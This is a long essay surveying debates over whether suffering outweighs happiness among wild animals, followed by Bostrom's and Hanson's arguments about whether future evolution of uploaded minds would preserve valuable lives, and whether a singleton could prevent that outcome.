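Suppose beauty does have value and we could measure it. If a valley's beauty is worth 100 units and the lives of its animals add up to −60, the valley has a total value of 40, so it may be better that it exists than that it does not. But the animals' lives still add up to −60, because the beauty does not improve them. A person can therefore believe that beauty outweighs suffering without having any reason to think the animals are doing well.

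Beauty is evidence that a process is good for its members only if we find it more often where they fare well than where they fare badly. The strongest form of positive aesthetics rules this out. If all untouched valleys are beautiful, then a valley where most animals thrive and one where most suffer will both be beautiful, and we can't use their beauty to tell them apart.

Parsons and Carlson's account of animal beauty offers more hope of a connection. If a beautiful animal is one that looks fit for what it does, its beauty may be a sign of good health. An optimist might have made this point to Schopenhauer. But it is evidence only about the animals we see. Rolston imagines a critic complaining that the losers never appear on the covers of wildlife magazines. He also acknowledges, in a passage Hettinger quotes, that about six young eagles starve for each one that reaches maturity.

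Predators can make the evidence even less reliable. Hettinger argues that they reduce ugliness in nature by removing sick and crippled prey. Two valleys might each have a herd of 100 deer, 20 of them lame. If wolves kill the lame deer in one valley, a visitor later sees 80 healthy animals. If a vet cures them in the other, a visitor sees 100. Both herds look splendid, so neither visitor can tell from the herd's beauty whether the lame deer were killed or cured.

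## Since 1995: whether suffering outweighs happiness in the wild

In many species, only a tiny fraction of the animals that hatch survive, and any assessment of how well wild animals' lives go has to include the ones that died. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed that scientists study which animals can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how people could improve those lives. He defined an animal's welfare as its good feelings minus its bad ones, weighted by intensity and duration.

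Darwin had judged that happiness prevails, but Ng thought that suffering does. One of his two arguments starts from the number of young that die. The other is a mathematical model with a mistake that he helped to correct in 2019.

### The argument from brood size

As with Paley's butterflies, each pair in a population of stable size leaves on average two young that survive to breed. The rest die first or never breed. A starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, so it loses fairly few young this way. But Ng also lists the American lobster, with 8,500 eggs at a spawning, the bullfrog, with 6,000 to 20,000, and the common scallop, with two million.

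The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta concludes from such figures that suffering predominates in nature. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Almost all animals belong to species that have very many young and give them little care.
2. Only about one of these young per parent survives.
3. Many of the others die soon after they begin to exist, usually in painful ways, such as by starving or when a predator catches them.
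4. A life that short contains a painful death and almost no enjoyment.
5. So most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and suffering far outweighs happiness overall.

Biologists have called prolific species of this kind r-selected, and species that raise a few well-protected young K-selected. Many biologists now criticise the theory behind these labels, but Horta's argument relies only on the fact that some species have far more young than can survive.

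The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Ng supported it by saying it is "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life", and he applied this to adults that never mate as well as to the young. The claim about adults is doubtful. Graham pointed out in a discussion with Groff, Ng's later co-author, that most ants never reproduce. It would be odd to infer from this alone that a worker ant has a bad life.

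Horta concedes that many of the young die before they can feel anything, that others may feel only dimly, that some die very quickly, and that some live long enough to enjoy themselves a little. He replies that even mild suffering adds up to an enormous total when enough animals undergo it. This is true of animals that suffer at least slightly, but eggs feel nothing as far as anyone knows, so even two million of them would add nothing to the total. The brood figures are therefore an upper limit on the number of victims, and the real number depends on how many eggs hatch and how early in life feeling begins.

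Whether suffering outweighs happiness also depends on which species can feel. Ng suggested that animals are conscious if they can choose between responses that their genes have not fixed in advance. A goose that sees an egg outside her nest will roll it back with her bill, but if someone takes the egg away partway through, she continues the same movement without it. The movement is therefore poor evidence that she is conscious, though she may still be, since people have reflexes too. Some birds, however, seem to decide whether to migrate for the winter. Ng thought that many biologists would accept that birds and mammals show such flexible behaviour, but he called it debatable in lower vertebrates and invertebrates, which include the species with the largest broods.

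He used an example to show why brood size matters. Suppose each adult has ten young, of which three survive, and that a survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare while a short life is worth −1. The ten lives add up to 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. The first population triples each generation while the second doubles, so the type that spreads faster also adds more misery. But this result depends on the value of a short life, because at −0.5 both broods would come to +2.5.

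### Ng's model and its correction

In his second argument, Ng asked why animals suffer at all, when small and large pleasures might steer them just as well. He answered that producing feelings uses resources, perhaps energy, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the one before. A moderate pleasure for success and a moderate pain for failure therefore use fewer resources than one enormous pleasure.

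To keep the mathematics manageable, Ng allowed only two outcomes. An animal either succeeds in breeding and feels enjoyment, or fails and suffers. The gap between the two feelings motivates it, so selection favours the widest gap that its resources allow. Where failure is common, widening the gap through suffering takes more resources because so many animals suffer. Each failure should therefore hurt less, relative to the enjoyment of success, than in a species where most animals succeed. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He still thought that the total suffering of the animals that fail would exceed the total enjoyment of those that succeed, and called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise. His proof relied on the shape of a curve in a diagram.

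Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, showed that the proof fails because diminishing returns alone don't guarantee its result, which depends on how fast they diminish. Returns diminish in each of the following three cases, which assume that nine animals fail for every one that succeeds. If feeling rises with the cube root of the resources it uses, total suffering is three times total enjoyment. If it rises with the square root, the two are equal. If it rises with the three-quarters power, which was Groff and Ng's counterexample, total enjoyment is 81 times total suffering.

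They proved that suffering predominates if the square of the function also has diminishing returns. Nobody has evidence or intuitions about whether it does, whereas people do have intuitions about Ng's original assumption.

Groff and Ng then worked through a logarithmic version, in which a cost of C produces ln(αC + 1) units of feeling. The symbols are:

- n, the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds
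- C_E, the cost of the enjoyment of one success
- C_S, the cost of the suffering of one failure
- M, the average budget for feelings per individual
- α, how much feeling a unit of cost buys

Selection maximises the gap between success and failure,

ln(αC_E + 1) + ln(αC_S + 1)

subject to the budget,

M = (C_E + nC_S) / (n + 1)

At the best division of the budget, moving a little of it from one feeling to the other would not widen the gap. Since a unit of cost added to each failure uses up n times as much of the budget as a unit added to the success, this happens when

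αC_E + 1 = n(αC_S + 1)

If n = 9 and α = 1, a budget of M = 1 per animal gives ten animals 10 units in total. The best division gives 9 units to the one success and a ninth of a unit to each of the nine failures. The table compares this with a budget ten times as large.

| | αM = 1 | αM = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of enjoyment, C_E | 9 | 54 |
| Cost of suffering per failure, C_S | 0.11 | 5.11 |
| Enjoyment of the one success | 2.30 | 4.01 |
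| Suffering of each failure | 0.11 | 1.81 |
| Suffering of all nine failures | 0.95 | 16.29 |
| Suffering minus enjoyment, per individual | −0.14 | +1.23 |

Enjoyment is greater in the first case and suffering in the second, although nine in ten animals fail in both. The balance changes sign when αM is about 1.37. Nobody has measured αM in any species, and it is not clear what would have to be measured. Groff and Ng suggest M might reflect the intensity of an animal's experience or the size of its body. But a larger animal may also need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would lower α.

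A higher failure rate can also either raise or lower suffering relative to enjoyment, because it adds sufferers but reduces how much each one suffers. If αM is 1.2, for example, a species with nine failures per success has slightly more enjoyment than suffering, but one with a million has slightly more suffering.

The choice of a logarithm is little more than a guess. People notice the difference between lines of 100 and 110 centimetres about as easily as the difference between lines of 10 and 11, which fits a logarithmic scale. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. But Groff, in a talk with the same title as the paper, said that applying either finding to the evolution of suffering required "huge leaps".

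The division into two outcomes is a more serious simplification, because the model assumes that only animals that breed enjoy anything and only animals that fail to breed suffer. But a young fish may enjoy a meal or two before it dies, and an adult that breeds has often been hungry. Groff and Ng accept that researchers would need a different model if feelings mainly serve to regulate mood or focus attention.

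The correction removes one reason to believe that suffering predominates but gives no reason to believe the opposite. As Groff said in the talk, it also does not directly challenge the argument from brood size. Still, the faulty proof may have made many people too confident. Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, observes that writers on the subject often cite Ng's paper along with other works that rely on it. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, complain that the original paper contained no empirical data and that its conclusion was still circulating two years after the correction.

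Tomasik is convinced that suffering predominates. Replying to Groff's summary of the correction, he said he had never considered the proof more than an extremely weak argument. He thought it better to watch videos of wild animals and read about their lives, though he admitted that people who do this may project their own feelings onto the animals. Groff agreed that such models deserve relatively little weight.

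### Short lives and quick deaths

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenge the claim that animals that die young have bad lives. They say that writers on the subject list the harms wild animals face but seldom their pleasures. An animal that feels hunger also enjoys food, and one that has been cold enjoys curling up in a den. Animals may also enjoy exploring, and there is evidence that birds find singing pleasant. Simply being alive may feel mildly good, because an animal that felt this way would have more reason to stay alive. Since these pleasures do not depend on breeding, an animal that dies young can have some of them.

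This last suggestion, about being alive, is the most speculative. A strong fear of danger would also keep an animal alive without making its ordinary hours pleasant.

Browning and Veit also argue that deaths are often less terrible than they look. Many predators kill quickly because their prey might otherwise escape, and a very young animal is likely to die almost at once. Hyenas and wild dogs take longer, but the victim may be in shock. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling "dreamy" while a lion held him, and noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Rats that have been near a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit think this makes sense because pain helps an animal rest and recover after an attack but may hinder its escape.

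The evidence is suggestive, but human reports vary, and some people who survived such attacks remember extreme pain and terror. Shock also doesn't relieve the suffering of an animal that starves over several days. Browning and Veit expect long deaths to be less intense and point out that even these are short compared with most animals' lives, but starvation takes up much of an animal's life if it dies soon after hatching.

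Their most useful objection concerns the last step of Horta's argument. Even if most animals have bad lives, it does not follow that there is more suffering than happiness, because the good lives may be much longer. They illustrate this with an example of Horta's, an Atlantic cod that lays two million eggs. Suppose that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that the young have a tenth of an adult's capacity to feel, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. This is equivalent to 200,000 seconds of an adult's suffering, or about 2.3 days. Two of the young survive and live for 16 years, or 5,840 days each. Browning and Veit rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the survivors' lives at only 0.1 out of 100, just above neutral:

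suffering = 2.3 × 100 = 230

happiness = 2 × 5,840 × 0.1 = 1,168

Happiness is about five times as great as suffering on these figures, although Browning and Veit put it at more than eight times. But if each young cod suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering would outweigh happiness. Horta had also supposed a one in ten chance that young cod feel anything, which isn't quite the same as their having a tenth of an adult's capacity to feel. On his version, if they do feel, their suffering is about twice as great as the survivors' happiness.

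The result also depends on how bad the worst pain can be. In the calculation, it is a thousand times as bad as the survivors' ordinary life is good. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik says he would give up several years of his life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. Someone who would give up three pleasant years to avoid ten minutes of agony is treating each minute of agony as more than 150,000 times as bad as an ordinary minute is good. At that ratio, the cods' suffering would outweigh their happiness by about thirty to one. Biologists could measure how many eggs hatch and how long the young take to die, but they can't observe this ratio directly, and people who agree about everything else could still disagree about it.

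### A week of life

*Most animals have bad lives* (2025), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends the pessimistic view against objections of this kind. He asks readers to imagine a week alone in a world full of monsters, with constant hunger, thirst and disease, followed by a painful death. He says nearly every conscious animal has a life like this. He adds that nobody would accept ten minutes of torture in exchange for an extra week of life, so even a pleasant week would not make up for such a death.

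The first comparison is unfair, because a person in that world would miss their friends and know what they had lost, whereas a newly hatched fish would not. The second is harder to answer. One reader replied that it may be better evidence about humans than about fish. People have few children and invest heavily in each, so losing a limb lowers a person's evolutionary fitness far more than a good meal raises it. For an animal with a tiny chance of ever breeding, one good meal or one mating might be worth a high risk of the same injury. If feelings track these effects on fitness, such an animal may have stronger pleasures and milder pains than we do, and might accept a trade that we would refuse.

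The blogger prefers to judge by animals' behaviour. Dying fish appear to be in intense pain, and flies that eat food laced with capsaicin, which makes chillies hot, pull at their mouths and thrash about. Such behaviour is better evidence than a model whose main quantity nobody has measured, but struggling is clearer evidence that an animal is trying to get away than of how bad it feels.

He also argues that if pain is wasted on animals that die young, pleasure is too, so selection should have weakened both. This doesn't hold in Groff and Ng's model, where only the few animals that succeed feel any pleasure. But it is a problem for anyone who claims both that young animals barely feel pain and that their short lives contain real pleasures. Browning and Veit accept that if young animals are only dimly sentient, their pleasures will be weaker along with their pains. A short life that is bad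 overall would then matter less, but it would still be bad.

### Whether unavoidable suffering becomes milder

In *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (February 2026), Lukas Gloor criticised the Evening Out Argument, his name for the idea that evolution makes suffering milder where it is very likely. He accepts that the argument may work for adult mayflies, which live for only a day or two and have little reason to protect their legs. But these mayflies have already spent much longer as nymphs, when avoiding injury would have been more useful.

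Sea turtles are Gloor's main counterexample. A turtle can have hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its limbs the whole time. Every turtle that breeds has survived the early dangers and then benefited from pain for decades. Gloor sees no reason why a hatchling should suffer less when a bird eats it, since evolution does not work to reduce suffering and would not delay the capacity for pain until the dangerous period is over.

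However, evolution could delay the onset of pain without compassion. Many abilities develop only when an animal can use them, and if pain takes many resources to produce and is of little use to a hatchling, selection might favour a later start. But pain may well be useful from the beginning to the few that survive. Nobody knows how many resources pain requires, so nobody knows how much a delay would save.

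Gloor's argument is stronger for hunger. An animal may learn from an injury to avoid whatever caused it, but hunger has to keep returning because the animal has to keep eating. If hunger faded whenever it became common, animals with little food would stop looking for it and starve. So where young animals usually die of hunger, we shouldn't expect them to feel it only faintly.

He says the same about fear in prey animals, which have to stay alert even when no predator is near. The false-alarm calculation gives a similar reason to expect frequent fear. Browning and Veit doubt that alertness always feels bad. Prey animals change where they feed when predators are about, but they may just be cautious, like a pedestrian at a busy road. Chronic stress also weakens the immune system, so selection should tend to limit it. In experiments, rats and mice became anxious after long exposure to predators,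 but these results are hard to apply to wild animals, which can usually try to get away.

Some suffering doesn't even help an animal pass on its genes. An animal can't groom away a parasite that lives inside it, and the parasite may benefit from keeping its host alive for a long time. Arthritis often develops after an animal has bred, when selection can do little to prevent it. Gloor adds that animals don't become permanently blissful by accident as often. An animal in constant pain may still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably stop looking for food. This is a good reason to expect extreme and lasting states to be bad more often than good. The argument is weaker for mild states, since a contented animal can still eat when it becomes hungry.

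In the comments, one reader argued that selection favours suffering because punishment often motivates animals better than reward. Gloor replied that an animal that has learned its lesson will avoid punishments and seek out rewards, so it may experience more of the rewards. The reader answered that many painful situations are hard to avoid even after learning. Gloor puts little weight on such theoretical arguments, including those on his own side, because it is easy to think of another consideration that supports the opposite conclusion. He would rather researchers studied individual animals closely.

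Another reader suggested putting a small camera and a fitness tracker on a deer. This would at least show how much time the deer spends eating, resting and running away. Tracking a newly hatched cod this way would be much harder, and the argument from brood size is mostly about animals like the cod.

### Vast suffering without a negative total

The case against relying on evolution for good outcomes depends on selection having involved vast suffering, not on suffering exceeding happiness. If the optimistic figures for cod are correct, the survivors' happiness outweighs the suffering of the young, but selection still did not prevent about 200,000 young in each brood from suffering before they die. Browning and Veit themselves say that nature contains a large amount of suffering, whether or not it predominates.

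This weaker claim does not depend on fish or insects. Suppose a pair of starlings lays one clutch of five eggs a year for three years. If the population is stable, about 13 of the 15 young never breed. Some die in the egg, but others die as chicks or after leaving the nest, and few people doubt that birds at those stages can feel hunger and pain.

A positive total would not make such deaths unimportant. Graham compared this to how people care about human poverty and disease even if the average person has a good life. *Wild animal suffering is the worst thing in the world* makes the same comparison. Horta points out that the distribution of happiness and suffering also matters in many moral theories, so a good life for one cod need not make up for the short, painful lives of thousands of others. Tomasik believes that no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering in other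 animals. He told Groff that most disagreement about the balance in nature comes from differences in moral values rather than about the facts.

Whether suffering outweighs happiness matters more when people have to decide how many wild animals there should be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of their lives are bad and generally favours reducing their numbers. Groff said that the uncertainty should make people pause before any radical action based on that belief. Browning and Veit argue that it would be better to improve animals' lives than to prevent them, even if suffering outweighed happiness, because improvement can create good lives as well as remove bad ones. Their preference is sound where people have a choice, but nobody yet knows how to give two million young cod good lives. Ng thought that lowering birth rates might one day greatly reduce the suffering, but he did not advocate trying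 it soon because people understood too little about how it would affect the rest of the ecosystem.

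## Since 2004: Bostrom's case against trusting future evolution

Even if suffering has outweighed happiness in nature so far, evolution might still lead somewhere good. Bostrom calls the expectation that it will the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. People who hold this view base it on evolution's past record, in which they include cultural and technological change as well as biology. They also count the past few centuries, when people became much richer and began to live much longer. Bostrom replies that much of the past success may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, it may not continue.

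### Why observers find a successful past

Suppose that life begins on a million planets and dies out on 99.9 per cent of them before observers evolve. The observers who evolve on the remaining thousand planets can all trace an unbroken line of ancestors back to simple cells. Observers would find the same kind of history if life had led to them on 99.9 per cent of planets. We therefore can't infer from our own ancestors' success which of these two universes we live in. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because someone has to exist to collect the evidence.

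The argument assumes that life began on many planets. If it had begun on only one, the existence of any observers would be surprising on the pessimistic hypothesis and would count against it. Observer selection also doesn't explain the rise in living standards since 1700, because people were already observing the world then and could have gone on doing so without that rise. An optimist can still cite it as evidence.

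Bostrom relies mainly on his other reply, which also applies to those gains. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, the causes that made things better in the past may stop doing so. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) prefers "technological development" to "progress" because greater technical power need not make things better. He also notes that what looks like a steady trend may be the rising half of a cycle, and that people living through it would have trouble telling the difference.

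In the same essay, he conjectures that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. If he is right and uploading is possible, someone will one day be able to copy a human mind into software, but that doesn't determine whether or how people will use the ability.

### Minds that outsource their abilities

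Bostrom asks how things could go wrong while evolution continued to produce complex and intelligent systems. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler.

In one scenario, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so uploads begin to hire abilities they used to have. An upload can do its accounts by buying time on an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hire an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to grow vegetables or knit cardigans. But they are less efficient, and over time they lose out to the uploads that outsource.

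Each purchase may be sensible for the upload making it, yet the process could end, without any upload wanting it, in a world of modules and colonies of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society might be far richer and more intricate than ours, but Bostrom calls it "uninhabited" because it would contain nobody whose welfare matters. He does not object to machines as such, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

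The scenario depends on separate modules being more efficient than whole minds, which may not be true. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient unit would then be about the size of a human mind. Firms similarly do some work in-house because finding and supervising contractors is expensive. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, because those brains can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to each other.

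The efficient modules would also have to lack consciousness. A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Lift Up Your Eyes* doubted that evolution would favour unconscious machines, because it favoured virtually everything else about us and so probably favoured consciousness too. This may well explain why animals are conscious, but a trait that is useful in a brain may be useless in a different kind of system. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. It is much less clear whether a module that made plans and struck bargains could also feel nothing.

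### Work without play

In Bostrom's other scenario, everyone remains conscious but life loses most of what makes it worth living. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenthood for their own sake. The inclination to do these things was adaptive in our evolutionary past, but in the future the fittest agents might do nothing but dull, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

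Bostrom doesn't claim that these workers would suffer. Selection might even favour workers who enjoyed drudgery, since reluctant ones would probably do it less well. If pleasure is all that makes a life good, a world full of such workers could be excellent. He calls it "radically impoverished" because he counts the lost activities themselves among the things that give life value. He calls agents that are conscious and keep an interest in such activities "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing.

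### Why present comfort may be temporary

People in rich countries have more money than their ancestors and plenty of time for play, which looks like good evidence against both scenarios, but Bostrom thinks this may be a passing phase. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and a woman would donate eggs, but few people want this. Our desires evolved when sex usually led to children and have not adapted to contraception, a mismatch Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium.

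If technology and society stayed exactly as they are, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control, unless cultures that favour large families spread first. He cites a twin study in which Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and women with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling.

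Birth rates affect comfort because average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for about two centuries, which seems to refute Malthus. Bostrom attributes this to slow population growth, since people want fewer children than they could have and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploads would need no time to mature, and those that wanted many copies of themselves would soon outnumber the rest.

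Suppose that the number of uploads doubled every day while the economy doubled every month, which would be an astonishing rate of growth by any historical standard. After 30 days, there would be 2^30 times as many uploads and only twice as much wealth:

income per head = 2 / 2^30 = 1 / 2^29 ≈ 1 / 537,000,000 of its original level

An income of $50,000 a year would shrink to less than a hundredth of a cent. The copying would actually slow down sooner, because nobody could afford the computers for more copies. If running one upload cost a thousandth of the original average income, incomes would fall to that level in a little over ten days. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long, since an exponentially growing population would soon outgrow the resources it could reach, even if settlers travelled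 at the speed of light.

Hanson expects incomes to fall even without uploads. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Good News About Subsistence*, he argues that if people remain free to choose how many children to have, some will inherit an inclination to double their numbers at least once a century. The economy cannot keep doubling that often forever, so income per head must eventually fall. Caplan agrees, with caveats, about flesh-and-blood lives. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's posts, begins with six ways humanity might avoid such a future. It also warns against calling an outcome inevitable just because we can't think of any more ways it might fail to happen.

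In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson revisits an earlier essay in which he called our era "the dreamtime". He had argued that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence and behaved more adaptively than we do, and that our distant descendants will too. Wealth cushions rich people's mistakes, so they "can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs".

### Hanson on the wages of copied minds

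Bostrom refers readers to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) for the economics of uploads. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. The copy would get none of her possessions and would have to find its own clients. She might agree if it could earn enough for a life she considered worth living. If wages were high, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money to buy its own brain and body.

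Every copy adds another contract lawyer to the market. An upload who reasons this way will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Just a few such uploads would therefore bring down the wages of the whole profession, and a large fraction of contract lawyers might be copies of one person.

Hanson argued that this would also change what people value. Uploads who refused low wages would make few copies, while those who thought even a hard life worth living would make many. Since copies inherit their original's values almost perfectly, the second group would soon be the majority. Lenders would speed this up by looking for borrowers who would accept the least. Uploads who made copies too eagerly would run short of money, so selection would favour whatever brought a line of copies the best long-term return. Uploads would keep leisure that made them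 more productive but give up "frills" that did not pay for themselves. Children would rarely be worth their cost. Uploads would also come to see deleting a recent copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

Yet Hanson expected total wealth to grow, so ordinary people who owned shares or land could get richer while their wages fell. He thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of forbidding copying. He was less worried than Bostrom partly because his uploads are still whole human minds. He thought the upload era would end when engineers learned to merge minds or split parts off them, and found what would come next particularly hard to predict. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario begins at about that point.

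### Whether art and play could survive as displays

Art might survive in a competitive world because it is useful as a signal. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. People may dance, joke and write poetry partly to show off qualities that others can't see directly. Bostrom considers whether signaling might also lead advanced minds to play, or even to remain conscious, and gives three reasons for doubt.

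Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds might also have simpler ways to prove their qualities. A bank already trusts a customer's financial statements more than an expensive watch, and if auditors could inspect a mind directly, it would not need to write poems to prove its intelligence. Finally, many extravagant displays have little value in themselves, and the same might be true of future ones. Bostrom mentions the potlatches at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth, and the posturing that leads to gang violence.

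The point about mates is the weakest of these, because displays can also impress rivals and allies, as when countries competed for prestige by trying to land people on the Moon. The point about auditing is more convincing. A signal has to be hard to fake, but honest senders need not put much effort into it, so minds that wrote poetry to prove their intelligence would be wasting effort once an inspection could prove it more easily. Bostrom admits that he can't rule out the hopeful possibility, but his doubts are enough to show that we shouldn't count on it.

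### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom points out that the new kinds of agent could outcompete eudaemonic agents in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose all their resources to the new agents and die out. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth falls towards zero.

Suppose that two groups begin with equal wealth, and that one grows continuously at 3 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent. After t years, the ratio of their wealth is

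e^(0.03t) / e^(0.02t) = e^(0.01t)

After 1,000 years, the faster group is about 22,000 (e^10) times as rich as the slower one, or about 17,000 times if growth is compounded once a year. The slower group has grown throughout and is nearly 500 million times as rich as when it started, but its share of total wealth has fallen from half to less than one part in 20,000.

Bostrom considers this a disaster as well, because the faster group would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. However, the slower group may still live as well as ever. How bad the outcome is depends on how much it matters that other good lives never come into existence, and people who think this doesn't matter at all have little reason to call it a disaster. The slower group might also not keep living this well, since neither group can grow exponentially for ever. When nothing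 is left to claim, the faster group can expand only by buying or seizing what the slower one owns. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could hold out in the long run.

Before then, the groups may compete for territory that nobody owns. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race to settle space in which whoever reaches an "oasis", such as a star, keeps it. Settlers land, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. If each oasis launched more seeds than were needed for one to survive the flight, the settlers at the frontier would multiply. Some of them could then launch fewer seeds sooner and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This would go on until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survived to settle another, so an oasis that launched a thousand seeds would lose 999 of them.

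After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier would mainly value whatever kept them there. They need not have started with such values, since anyone who stopped to build a lasting civilisation would fall behind the frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. His model assumes that settlers vary in their aims, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases. Hanson (2008) makes the importance of coordination explicit in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writing that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

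### Changing what is fit

Even if the non-eudaemonic agents are fitter, it doesn't follow that they deserve to inherit the world. Huxley illustrated this with lichens, and Bostrom uses a plague that kills all mammals, which would show that the germs were fitter but wouldn't make their victory good.

If a bad future is the default, one response is to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original, so random copying errors would not be much of a problem. But minds could also change in unforeseen ways when they combined modules, acquired new abilities, or learned and matured. To prevent all such changes, a society might need a total ban on experiment and enhancement, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves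 and give up leisure to get ahead.

Bostrom therefore proposes to change the fitness function, much as Huxley's gardener did. A government could ban outsourcing, but would then lose all the useful work that outsourcing does. He thinks it would be more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the example of the two equally rich groups, suppose the government takes 0.5 per cent of the faster group's wealth each year and gives it to the slower group. Both then grow at 2.5 per cent, and the slower group keeps its half. Bostrom does not aim to eliminate non-eudaemonic agents, because many would be harmless or useful. Robots that feel nothing might produce so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources, even if their share of the total was smaller.

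An economist might ask why a government needs to do this, when people who value art and friendship can spend their own money on them. Bostrom gives three reasons:

- Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others, either by force or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws.
- Eudaemonic agents might change their values over the ages, or have offspring who do not share them. As a partial safeguard, someone could give a trusted friend, or a copy of themselves, the power to reverse changes that they would not have approved of beforehand.
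- A million people might all want eudaemonic lives to exist in the distant future. Since each person's contribution would make almost no difference, they might all spend their money on something else.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would do

Suppose that only one country adopts the tax. Its wealth grows at 2.5 per cent a year, while that of a neighbour made up entirely of outsourcers grows at 3 per cent. In 1,000 years, the neighbour's wealth increases about 148-fold relative to the taxed country's. The tax has stopped selection between groups at home, but selection between countries now works against the taxed country. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might abandon its policy long before rivals overtook it.

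Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at its highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that included some way to enforce itself. Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone and allow experiments, since it could intervene later if one turned out badly. To keep its laws in force across space, it might send out only settlers who had a fundamental desire to obey them and to pass that desire on to their descendants.

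The argument depends on the assumption that a country that falls far enough behind in wealth will eventually lose its independence or give up its policy. If defence took far fewer resources than attack, a slower country could keep its laws and territory indefinitely, though it would still lose the race for unclaimed space. Bostrom doubts that the less efficient side would always die out in a war, because intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances. If they could also prove that their commitments were permanent, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance on good terms and be safe afterwards. But he notes that such an alliance would be a kind of singleton, and that war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one. Whether good values are really at a disadvantage in such competition became a separate subject of debate in the following decade.

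The remedy, a singleton, could be worse than the problem. Bostrom acknowledges that it might turn into a global and permanent oppressive regime. Rivals can now defeat a cruel state and its victims can sometimes escape abroad, but a singleton would have no rivals and its victims would have nowhere to go. Even a well-meaning singleton would have to decide which activities to subsidize, without competitors whose example could show that it had chosen badly. Bostrom also suggests that better surveillance and lie detection could help bring a singleton about, but they would also help a dictator stay in power.

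For these reasons, Bostrom treats what we should do now as a separate question, even if a bad future is the default and only a singleton could prevent it.

### Whether lives near subsistence would be bad

In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, Hanson writes that people keep asking why he isn't horrified by a future of trillions of copied minds on near-subsistence wages. He answers that poor people's lives usually contain plenty of joy, though less than rich people's, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He recommends a documentary in which Haitians play and smile as they remember lost relatives. He lists the five happiest nations as Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico, and says far more people call themselves happy than unhappy, even in poor countries.

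This is a good reason not to assume that a poor life is a bad one, but it is weaker evidence about the future Hanson predicts. The film-makers grew up in Haiti among large families, packs of friends and traditional stories. Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate such things, and Hanson himself predicts in his essay on uploads that they will give up frills and seldom have children. If Haitians are happy because of their families and friends, we can infer little from their happiness about uploads who have neither.

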